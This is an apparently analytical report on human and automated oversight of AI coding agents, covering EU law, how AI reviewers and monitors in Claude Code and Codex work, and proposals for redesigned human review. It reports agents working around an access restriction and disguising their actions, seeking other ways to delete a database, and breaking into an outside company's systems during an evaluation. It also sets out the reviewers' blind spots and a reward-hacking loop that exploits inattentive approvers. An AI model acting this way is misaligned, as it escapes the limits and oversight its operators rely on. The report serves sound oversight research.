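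Article 14 of the EU AI Act leaves more room for automation than the phrase "human oversight" suggests. Paragraph 3 allows providers to build oversight measures into the system, and an AI reviewer that halts suspicious actions could be one of them. A deployer might let that reviewer handle nearly all cases and still comply, if trained people could understand what was happening, override the reviewer and stop the system. The Act doesn't specify how often those people would have to check, which depends on the risk.

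The GDPR leaves less room for AI to replace human reviewers. If one model rejects a loan application and another confirms the rejection, the decision is still fully automated because no human took part. Where an exception permits automated decisions, a company could use a second model to check them, but it would still have to provide a person if an applicant asked for one.

We cannot tell from the wording of the law whether these requirements are wise. Legislators could let a machine confirm a biometric match if it proved more reliable than two people. But catching more errors would not make the machine answerable for its decisions or give it the authority to accept a risk on someone else's behalf.

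### Blame without control

The main objection to keeping people in the loop is that a nominal reviewer takes the blame for a system they could not control. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator may absorb the moral and legal responsibility for an automated system's failure, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

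Elish's examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. Operators had no direct indicator of the water level and had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made the accident worse, but they were acting on false information. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe that set off the failure.

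In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and primary control passed from the computers to the pilots. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots do more monitoring than flying. One pulled the nose up, although the way out of a stall is to push it down. The stall became so extreme that the computer rejected its readings and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots, although the plane still had a type of sensor that Airbus had begun to replace.

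Flight 447 also counts against the argument that people should stay in the loop to handle unforeseen cases. The automation disconnected in a situation its designers had not provided for, leaving the problem to pilots who had little practice because the automation usually did the flying.

A reviewer can be partly at fault and still take too much of the blame. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's own automatic braking was disabled in autonomous mode. The EDPS notes that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. She was careless, but blaming her alone ignores the responsibility of whoever disabled the braking.

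Elish chose prominent accidents to explain a concept, so they don't show how often reviewers take undeserved blame. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its display showed that no dose had been delivered. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public.

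Green extends the objection to public policy. If people cannot reliably correct an algorithm, requiring them to oversee it makes a faulty system look safe to adopt. The requirement also shifts responsibility from the officials who chose the system to the staff who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The EU's rule that two people must confirm a match might not have helped, because the law allows police to be exempted from it.

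Green finds the same problem in *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, so long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that changes none is pointless. If the court did not trust the score, letting judges ignore it did not make it more accurate.

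Green's objection would still partly apply even if reviewers made no mistakes. They might catch every false match from a facial recognition system, but their presence would also make it harder to argue that the police should not use one.

### How supporters can reply

Green would let governments keep human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify adopting an algorithm in writing and provide evidence that its staff can oversee it, preferably from experiments with laypeople and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green accepts mostly or fully automated decisions where the algorithm is trustworthy and the task needs little discretion, and warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. Under this proposal, people would keep their authority over which risks to accept, but would exercise much of it when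 deciding whether to adopt the system.

The EDPS addresses the problem of blame by placing much of the responsibility on organisations. They must make sure that overseers have the power, knowledge and motivation to intervene, allow enough time for review, and protect staff who overrule the system. Such support was missing in parts of Poland's employment service, where advisers could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so.

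These conditions are hard to meet, partly because of problems that a better interface would not fix. In a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals, which the EDPS cites, participants did not tend to prefer an AI system's fair recommendations over unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

The AI Act partly meets the objection, because it places duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual reviewer. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says who the required human is. Article 26 does set requirements for that person's training and authority, but companies choose who fills the role. According to McClune, they often choose an existing employee, and some have brought back laid-off senior staff as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. McClune gives no figures for how common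 this is. The Act's larger gap is that Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but does not expressly require anyone to test whether they do. Green found the same gap in earlier policies.

Green's and Elish's objections apply most strongly to someone who approves actions they cannot assess, such as a script they have not read. The objections apply least to an official who hears an appeal, has the whole file and can reverse the decision, because they control the outcome they are accountable for.

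## The case for automated review, and how AI reviewers work

The companies that build AI reviewers largely accept that a person who approves a script without reading it adds little protection. They would rather have a model approve most actions and have people review only the few that need a person. They argue that AI systems now do more than people have time to read, that people tire of checking, and that a reviewer with one narrow job is under no pressure to finish the agent's task.

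### More work than people can check

Emre Kazim, co-chief executive of the AI governance vendor Holistic AI, argues in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026) that people can no longer supervise AI one decision at a time. A single fraud-detection model may evaluate millions of transactions an hour, and it would take nearly 2,800 people to check one million of them in that hour at ten seconds each. Kazim also dismisses weekly reviews and sampled audits, because a failure such as runaway advertising spending can spread before anyone looks. Holistic AI and similar companies stand to gain if others accept his argument.

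Coding agents take far fewer actions, but each approval prompt stops the work until someone answers. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who usually runs three or four sessions at once. One agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. An approval prompt at 10:15 could have stopped it until morning. Before Anthropic released auto mode, he had begun building his own version, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack.

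Some of the volume of requests, though, comes from poorly set sandbox boundaries. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for its AI reviewer, advises users who face too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, for instance by adding a scratch folder the agent may write to. The argument from volume supports an AI reviewer only for the requests that remain after such adjustments.

### Tired people and single-minded agents

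Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, criticised human review in an interview with The Register in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he compared it to responding to alarms in an emergency room. A nurse responds to every alarm on the first day, but after weeks of false alarms the nurse's discipline slips, and eventually a real emergency goes unanswered. Brandwine said people who approve agents' actions also start well, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job."

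Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that Amazon profits if its customers can run thousands of agents without waiting for people. But Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon itself added senior engineer reviews of AI-assisted changes after an incident involving advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. These reviews are compatible with Amazon's criticism of human-in-the-loop oversight, because examining a finished change is a very different job from answering a prompt every few minutes.

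Anthropic's experiment with paid testers partly supports Brandwine. Anthropic reports that the testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the AI reviewer's rate stayed flat. The testers' attention did decline, but they missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, which suggests that rest breaks or shorter shifts would not have helped much.

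Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI argue that an agent's training rewards it for completing the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. A separate reviewer has the narrower job of deciding whether one action should go ahead. Keeping that decision separate also lets the company test and improve its approval policy without changing the agent.

Brandwine describes the same pressure at Amazon. An agent asked to upgrade a database may fixate on deleting and recreating it. If the agent learns that it lacks permission to delete the database, it looks for another way to do so. Amazon had much better results when it told the agent why the action was harmful.

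A reviewer can be separate from the agent it reviews without being independent of it. Kazim acknowledges the objection that AI overseeing AI is like the police governing themselves, and replies that one system should watch another under rules that people write, with actions that people can inspect and reverse. However, Claude Code and Codex each use an agent and a reviewer from the same company, so the reviewer may share the agent's blind spots.

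Most supporters of automated review still want a person to answer for the result. Brandwine calls his alternative "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs record that an agent acted for a named employee, and that employee is responsible if the agent causes an outage. IBM has also called for human accountability at every stage of AI development, and warned that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". Holding an employee responsible meets the demand for a named person in charge, but it could also produce another moral crumple zone if the employee had little say over what the agent could do.

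### Anthropic's auto mode

Anthropic describes three tiers of agent actions in auto mode, and the AI reviewer checks only the third. The first tier covers actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, and commands that a user's narrow allow-rules permit. The second covers edits inside the project folder, which go ahead without review because the user can inspect and undo them with version control. The third covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere and the launch of other agents. Some edits in the second tier cannot be undone, however, because version control can restore only work that someone has saved to it.

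Claude Code handles a few extreme commands with a fixed rule instead. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code does not automatically approve a command it recognises as deleting the whole home directory in any mode, although users who bypass permission checks can turn that protection off. The command that wiped a Mac in December 2025 also targeted the whole home directory. A fixed rule works well here because hardly anyone wants to run such a command.

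The AI reviewer first does a quick check of each action that reaches it, giving a one-word answer without reasoning, under instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is to allow, the action runs. If the answer is to block, the model does a slower check, looking at the same material again and reasoning step by step, and that second answer decides the matter. Most actions therefore need only one word of output. The slower check takes fairly little extra computation because it can reuse most of the work from the quick one.

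The slower check is meant to remove false alarms. In Anthropic's test on its employees' tool calls, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it can only release actions, and some of those it releases are dangerous, so it also raised the miss rate on real cases of overreach from 6.6% to 17%. Using the quick check alone would have been safer, but it would have interrupted ordinary work far more often.

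In Claude Code, the AI reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, meaning the commands and other actions it attempts. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations because an agent might claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and the reviewer might believe it. It also removes the results that tools return, since hostile instructions usually arrive in web pages and files. If a page led the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the reviewer would not see the page, but it would see the agent trying to send passwords without the user having asked it to, which is enough to justify a block.

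Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs. When it also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it became worse at spotting overreach, possibly because the agent's framing influenced its decision. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. The version that Anthropic chose has limits too. For example, if an agent cancels a computing job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

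Because the agent reads web pages and files, a separate scanner checks them first. If it finds a likely prompt injection, it leaves the text in place and adds a warning for the agent. To succeed, an attack has to get past the scanner, divert the agent from its task, and then produce an action that looks acceptable to a reviewer that has not read the hostile text.

Much of the reviewer's work is deciding whether the user has authorised an action. Anthropic's configuration guide separates limits that the user can lift from limits that the user cannot. By default, the AI reviewer will not approve sending private data outside the user's trusted systems, even on request. To do that, the user must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The reviewer also blocks a force push, which overwrites a shared copy of a project's history, but the user can lift that block by asking for the exact action,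 as in "force-push this branch". A general request such as "clean up the repo" does not authorise it.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the AI reviewer blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction, whatever the agent concludes. However, the reviewer finds these limits by rereading the conversation at each check, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. If Claude Code drops the "don't push" message, the reviewer loses an instruction that a person would probably remember, even though the reviewer does not tire in a long session as a person might. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen.

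Delegation makes consent harder to trace. An agent can hand part of its job to another agent, which receives the instructions as if a user had written them, so everything the second agent did would appear authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the delegated task before the second agent starts, reviews each action it takes, and reviews its full record of work at the end. If the final review finds a problem, the first agent still gets the results, along with a warning.

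When Claude Code's AI reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and instructions to look for a safer route without working around the block. A false alarm usually means the agent has to retry once. If the reviewer fails to give an answer, Claude Code blocks the action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and it returns to auto mode once the user approves the action in question.

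That fallback works only if a user is present. In March 2026, Anthropic said that a run with no user to ask would end when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working. An agent that repeatedly attempts something harmful can therefore continue when nobody is watching, and the AI reviewer might mistakenly approve one of the later attempts.

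### OpenAI's Auto-review

Auto-review is more closely tied to a sandbox. Codex can work freely inside set limits, and a request goes to the AI reviewer only when the agent asks to cross them, for instance to contact a website or edit a file in another folder. OpenAI describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox stays the same, and a model answers most of the requests that would otherwise go to a person. Some still go to the user, such as requests to control a desktop application. Claude Code can combine auto mode with a sandbox but does not require one, so its AI reviewer sometimes works without that protection.

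Trębacz and colleagues took a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, which gives a rough idea of how work is divided among the sandbox, the AI reviewer and the user.

| What happened | Actions | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, without review | 9,280 | 92.8% |
| Went to the AI reviewer | 720 | 7.2% |
| Approved by the AI reviewer | 713 | 7.13% |
| Refused by the AI reviewer | 7 | 0.07% |
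| Refused, and the agent found a safer way to continue | 4 | 0.04% |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 | 0.03% |

The sandbox accounted for most of the reduction in prompts to the user. The AI reviewer then approved 99% of the remaining requests, so the user had to handle three instead of 720. The proportions would differ in a company with a tighter sandbox or riskier work.

Trębacz and colleagues do not report how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. In a separate test, the AI reviewer caught about 90% of synthetic cases of overreach. If it did equally well here, and all seven refusals were correct, it probably let through about one harmful action. Auto-review did not check the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, where an agent can still damage the project it is working on.

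The reviewer is a Codex agent. It reads the exact request and a condensed transcript, which usually includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results. It does not see the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts without changing anything, though it rarely does. At launch it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. In OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at recognising risk and working out what the user wanted.

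OpenAI thus shows its reviewer much of the material that Anthropic removes. A reviewer that reads tool results can see where a job number came from, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written, and updates in which the agent may be justifying its actions. Anthropic's experiment favours leaving this material out, but Anthropic ran it on its own model and test cases, so the result may not apply to Codex.

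When Auto-review refuses an action, Codex gives the agent the reasons and tells it not to pursue the same result through a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Inside OpenAI, agents found an acceptable alternative more than half the time. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. OpenAI limits repeated refusals partly to discourage agents from gaming the reviewer. If a review times out, Codex tells the agent that the delay does not prove the action unsafe.

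The user can approve an action that the AI reviewer refused, but the approval covers only that exact action and one retry. The reviewer takes the approval into account when it assesses the retry, but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. Employers can write part of that policy, so the reviewer may be enforcing a decision the employer made in advance, against the user's wishes.

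### OpenAI's monitor of finished sessions

Auto mode and Auto-review hold up the agent while they decide, so they have to be quick. OpenAI also uses an AI reviewer that checks its own staff's coding agents after they have acted. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. It reads the whole conversation, including tool calls, their results and the agent's chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts). It then assigns a category and a severity level, and alerts people to suspicious cases.

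The monitor covered more than 99.9% of this internal traffic as of March 2026, and most of what it missed ran in local or custom setups. Over five months it reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them because OpenAI was testing the system. Those cases went to the company's safety oversight and security incident teams. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for serious cases such as coherent scheming, where a model strategically pursues a hidden aim.

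The volume of sessions is a strong argument for automated review here. Spending one minute on each of 10 million sessions would occupy about 190 full-time staff for the same five months. A thousand alerts comes to about seven a day, which a small team can investigate properly. Automated review also gives users some privacy, because human reviewers see only the conversations that the monitor flags.

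The alerts have led to changes. In one session, an agent that met an "Access is denied" error tried several ways around the restriction and disguised part of what it was doing before switching to an approach that followed the rules. OpenAI concluded that its instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them. Similar incidents became rarer but did not stop.

OpenAI's monitor reads the agent's private reasoning, while auto mode ignores even the agent's public explanations. Anthropic regards the two approaches as complementary. A model that conceals bad reasoning may still attempt an action that breaks a rule, and reading a model's reasoning may reveal intentions that its actions don't. Reading the reasoning is less risky when the review happens after the action, because the action didn't depend on the monitor's approval, but a persuasive explanation could still lead the monitor to overlook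 something.

OpenAI does not yet know how much the monitor misses in ordinary use. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported through other channels, but that comparison leaves out any problem that both the monitor and the employees missed.

OpenAI's security team also uses AI to interpret alerts from other software. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that ordinary security tools can record that a file changed or a program started, but not why. When one of these tools reports something unusual on a computer that runs Codex, an AI system reads the agent's logs to find the user's request, the approvals and the results. The security team then uses this analysis to decide whether the activity was normal, an honest mistake or something worse.

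People can still misjudge an alert. On 27 June 2026, a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in an internal evaluation. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

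Part of the problem was that warnings did not reach the right people. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that an internal team had seen some of the message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant that activity was. The evaluations also ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public systems. High coverage of staff coding sessions therefore gave little information about the company's riskiest use of agents.

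OpenAI responded by putting much more computing power into monitoring chains of thought, so that it can intervene sooner. Investigators had also used lessons from the incident to make the monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour. OpenAI says it now monitors all full sessions, including the models' reasoning, during internal development and use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models. The earlier monitor's 30-minute delay would still have been too long to prevent a deletion that takes seconds. OpenAI has said a faster monitor could eventually check actions before they run.

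### Where the designers still want a person

Both companies warn against relying on these tools alone. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it said the AI reviewer should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and that switching to auto mode might be a step backward for someone who already checked every action carefully. In August 2026, it still advised users to review for themselves any high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). For organisations that use Claude Code's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, manual mode is the default.

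OpenAI gives a similar warning about Auto-review. Both people and automated attackers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect any system of this kind to offer firm guarantees. They also say Auto-review is not a defence against scheming. A model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions. OpenAI relies on other monitoring for that risk.

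Some of Anthropic's customers decide for themselves which agent actions to review by hand. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most of his work but checks each tool call himself when an agent is changing production infrastructure. The engineer weighs the time auto mode would save against how catastrophic a mistake could be.

Other customers make exceptions for messages. The Nuro engineer reviews each comment an agent writes on a colleague's pull request before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. A bad comment is unlikely to destroy anything, but both men want the authority to decide what an agent tells other people on their behalf, which a more accurate reviewer would not give them.

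Users can add such checkpoints without leaving auto mode. A rule can require a person's approval for a particular command, and it applies before the AI reviewer sees the action. But Anthropic warns that these rules match the text of a command, so the same action written another way may not trigger the approval prompt.

The advice to have people check the most dangerous changes seems at odds with Anthropic's own experiment, in which people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the AI reviewer did. The advice makes sense if people are much better at reviewing a few important actions than at answering a stream of routine prompts. The experiment did not test that, because the testers met the dangerous command in the middle of an ordinary session, in a project that was not their own, and nobody had told them that this prompt was the important one.

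## The case for redesigning human review

Supporters of automated review take the poor results of Anthropic's testers as a reason to let a model answer approval prompts. Others think the prompts are poorly suited to people, and that companies should try redesigning the review before replacing human reviewers.

Mitchell and colleagues make the fullest case for redesign. They argue that developers build products around the agent. The interface shows the agent's plans, reasoning and commands as it produces them, and the user has to work out which ones matter. A product built around the reviewer would start from what a person needs to know to judge an action and how long a person can concentrate.

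### How overseeing an agent weakens the overseer

The argument for redesigning human review extends *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Bainbridge argued that companies automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. As the machine does more, the operator gets less practice and is left with the hardest cases.

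Mitchell and colleagues think that using agents makes people worse at overseeing them, over both hours and years. Within a session, the agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so the user loses track of what it is doing and why. Over a longer period, users lose skills because the agent does the work that kept them in practice. People who learn a job with an agent may never acquire those skills.

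The evidence is better for the short-term effect, because Anthropic's testers got worse during a session. For the long-term effect, Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into earlier automation, studies of students who use chatbots, and developers' accounts of their own work. One study they cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is a very different task from reviewing an agent's commands. They call for research on how far reviewers' abilities decline in different workplaces.

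They also describe a feedback loop that could make agents harder to review. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and often judge deployed agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users object. Suppose a tired user approves a plan because it reads well. If the developer counts the approval as a success, training will favour plans that are confidently worded and easy to skim, and users will approve the next version's plans with even less thought. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its developer measures success, and it can happen without the developer intending it. Here the model exploits the reviewer's inattention.

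Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not show it happening in a particular product. It also requires a developer to train models on approvals or use approvals to select models. A developer could weaken the loop by checking approvals against a separate measure of how carefully people reviewed and leaving careless approvals out of the training data.

### Fewer decisions, with better evidence

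The simplest remedy is to ask people to make fewer, larger decisions. Software can check whatever needs no judgement, and the agent can finish a logical unit of work before showing all the changes together. The agent can also ask users to approve a plan. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, though that doesn't show they reject the right ones. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

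Larger decisions also have to reach a person early enough, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends placing human checkpoints where that person can still change the outcome. An agent that keeps working while it waits for an answer may build on a step that the person later rejects. If the agent stops everything, one unclear case holds up unrelated low-risk tasks. The same work recommends that, in each request, the agent state what is at stake, ask a question the person can answer in one line, list the options with a recommendation, and explain why it can't decide alone. The agent that set out to delete branches on a remote server could have asked whether the user wanted to delete the shared copies or only their own.

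People are more likely to agree with an AI system's recommendation if they see it before forming their own judgement. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also propose deliberate pauses, known as cognitive forcing. A reviewer might have to record a judgement before seeing the AI's, choose between several options, or say what evidence would change their mind. The EDPS gives the example of clinics that encourage radiologists to judge a scan before they see the system's assessment. A radiologist can read the scan unaided, but a coding agent's user may have no idea which command should come next, so this approach suits them less well. Some studies found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but at least one test of it failed.

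Another remedy is to put the evidence beside the decision. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, with twelve participants in each. In the first, employees of a large technology company used the standard display, a long log of steps with summaries. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer.

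The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with an explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. The three summaries covered different tasks, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap.

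For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the checklist. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were also 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. A modest gain in accuracy could easily go undetected in a study of twelve people. Still, a clearer display may save time and reassure reviewers without helping them catch more errors.

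Reviewers may need a different kind of evidence as well as a neater display. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a specific fault. Explanations can also do harm. In an experiment with 220 clinicians, cited by the EDPS, incorrect antidepressant recommendations made treatment choices significantly less accurate when the recommendations came with limited but easily understood explanations.

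### Keeping reviewers alert and in practice

Better requests won't help much if a reviewer gets too many of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. If requests exceed it, the organisation should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Most products instead let the agents determine how fast requests arrive. Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforced breaks, shifts for long tasks, and rotation between work with and without AI. These proposals draw partly on older research into fatigue and the monitoring of automated systems, but neither paper tests them on people who review AI agents.

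Regular practice without AI is meant to prevent the slower loss of skill. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a proportion of decisions for people, which would also give an organisation a record of how well its staff do alone. But if the AI system is more accurate than the staff, the people whose cases go to a human will get worse decisions on average. Practising on simulated or past cases would avoid that.

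Planted errors can keep reviewers alert and measure their performance. Airports use a version called Threat Image Projection. At unpredictable moments, the software adds a fictional threat, such as a weapon, to the X-ray image of a bag. The screener has to respond, then immediately learns whether they caught it. A screener might otherwise go months without seeing a threat. The EDPS recommends the technique but gives no figure for how much it improves detection.

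A company could plant known bad actions among an agent's requests in the same way, as long as the software never carried them out. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer. Reid and colleagues would also replay past cases. Experts would first establish the right answer with plenty of time and information, and the organisation would then see what reviewers catch under their normal workload. The difference would show how much the conditions of review contribute to the misses. But planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the plants.

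### Looking for patterns across an organisation

An organisation can also look for trends that no single reviewer would notice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving as much as before, whether they overrule the agent less often, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise. None of these signs is conclusive, because reviewers may also overrule an agent less often when it has improved. Planted errors can help show whether the agent has improved or reviewers have become less careful. If many reviewers miss the same kind of planted error, the interface or the training is more likely to be the cause than individual carelessness.

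This monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use the data to rate employees. It can also distort behaviour. A reviewer whose manager tracks the time spent on each decision can leave a request open for a minute without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues would remove output targets that discourage scrutiny and bar people from reviewing work they would benefit from approving.

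*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that people also review a sample of the cases that no automated check flagged, to estimate how much those checks miss. This takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If one unflagged action in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no harmful actions. The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also notes that sampling does not help people whose cases nobody selected.

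*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. It proposes replacing claims that a human is in the loop with explicit tests of whether the reviewer can detect, contest and stop harm.

### READY and the reviewer's success rate

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), a framework from the company Scale AI that makes the reviewer's performance part of the decision to deploy an agent. An organisation first chooses how often the agent and its reviewers together must get the right result. It then runs the agent on representative cases with known answers, and uses some of those cases to find the cheapest rule for sending work to a person. It tests that rule, unchanged, on the remaining cases. The agent qualifies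 only if a cautious statistical estimate of the combined reliability, not just the average result, meets the target.

If reviewers succeed equally often whichever cases they receive, the reliability of the whole system is

*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*

where *c* is the share of cases accepted without review, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end with the right result. The last of these, the reviewer's success rate, differs from the catch rate, because a reviewer also lowers it by overturning correct answers.

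Suppose an agent handles 1,000 insurance claims and would get 810 right on its own. It sends the 300 it is least sure about to a person and gets 630 of the other 700 right, or 90%. If the reviewer also gets 90% right, that adds 270, for a total of 900. If the reviewer gets only 60% right, that adds 180, for a total of 810. The company would then be paying for 300 reviews and getting no more claims right than the agent would alone.

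| Share of claims sent to a person | Accuracy on the claims the agent keeps | Whole system, if reviewer is right 90% of the time | If right 75% of the time | If right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 30% | 90% | 90% | 85.5% | 81% |
| 50% | 94% | 92% | 84.5% | 77% |
| All | None kept | 90% | 75% | 60% |

More review helps only up to a point. With a reviewer who is right 75% of the time, reviewing half the claims gives a slightly worse result than reviewing 30%, because the reviewer introduces more errors than they fix. The extra work may also make the reviewer less accurate. If moving from 300 claims to 500 lowered a reviewer's accuracy from 90% to 80%, the system's reliability would fall from 90% to 87%. The formula also gives the minimum accuracy a reviewer needs. For the system to reach 85% reliability with 30% of claims under review, the reviewer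 must be right at least 73% of the time.

Chatrath and colleagues tried the framework on 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audit cases. In one type of case, the system had to determine whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence, and cases below a threshold went to a clinician. Without clinician review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a 76% accuracy target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to clinicians and Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%, largely because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted which of its answers were wrong.

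However, no clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. When they lowered that to 80%, 68.8% of GPT-5.4's cases and 41.6% of Sonnet 5's had to go to a person. Across all the systems and targets they tried, the average share rose from 53% to 76%. The framework also gives the lowest reviewer success rate at which each chosen rule would still qualify, which was 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4. An organisation could compare that minimum with its own staff's success rate on planted and replayed cases.

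The case study leaves out two other difficulties. First, cases that an agent is unsure about may be harder for people too, so the reviewer's success rate may depend on which cases the agent sends. Second, the clinicians would have reviewed finished answers, but a coding agent can delete files long before it finishes. Chatrath and colleagues leave large-scale tests of intervention during a task to future work.

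### Friction, volume and the replies

Pauses and questions annoy people, and many users of coding agents had already bypassed ordinary approval prompts. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike designs that reduce overreliance. Their proposals would limit the annoyance by reserving pauses and questions for consequential actions and letting software check the rest. Many other remedies, such as rotation, audits and separating reviewers from those who benefit, don't depend on users being patient when they approve an action.

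This reply works best where an employer can set the rules and pay for the time. A programmer working alone can turn off a pause as easily as a prompt, and has no colleague to rotate with.

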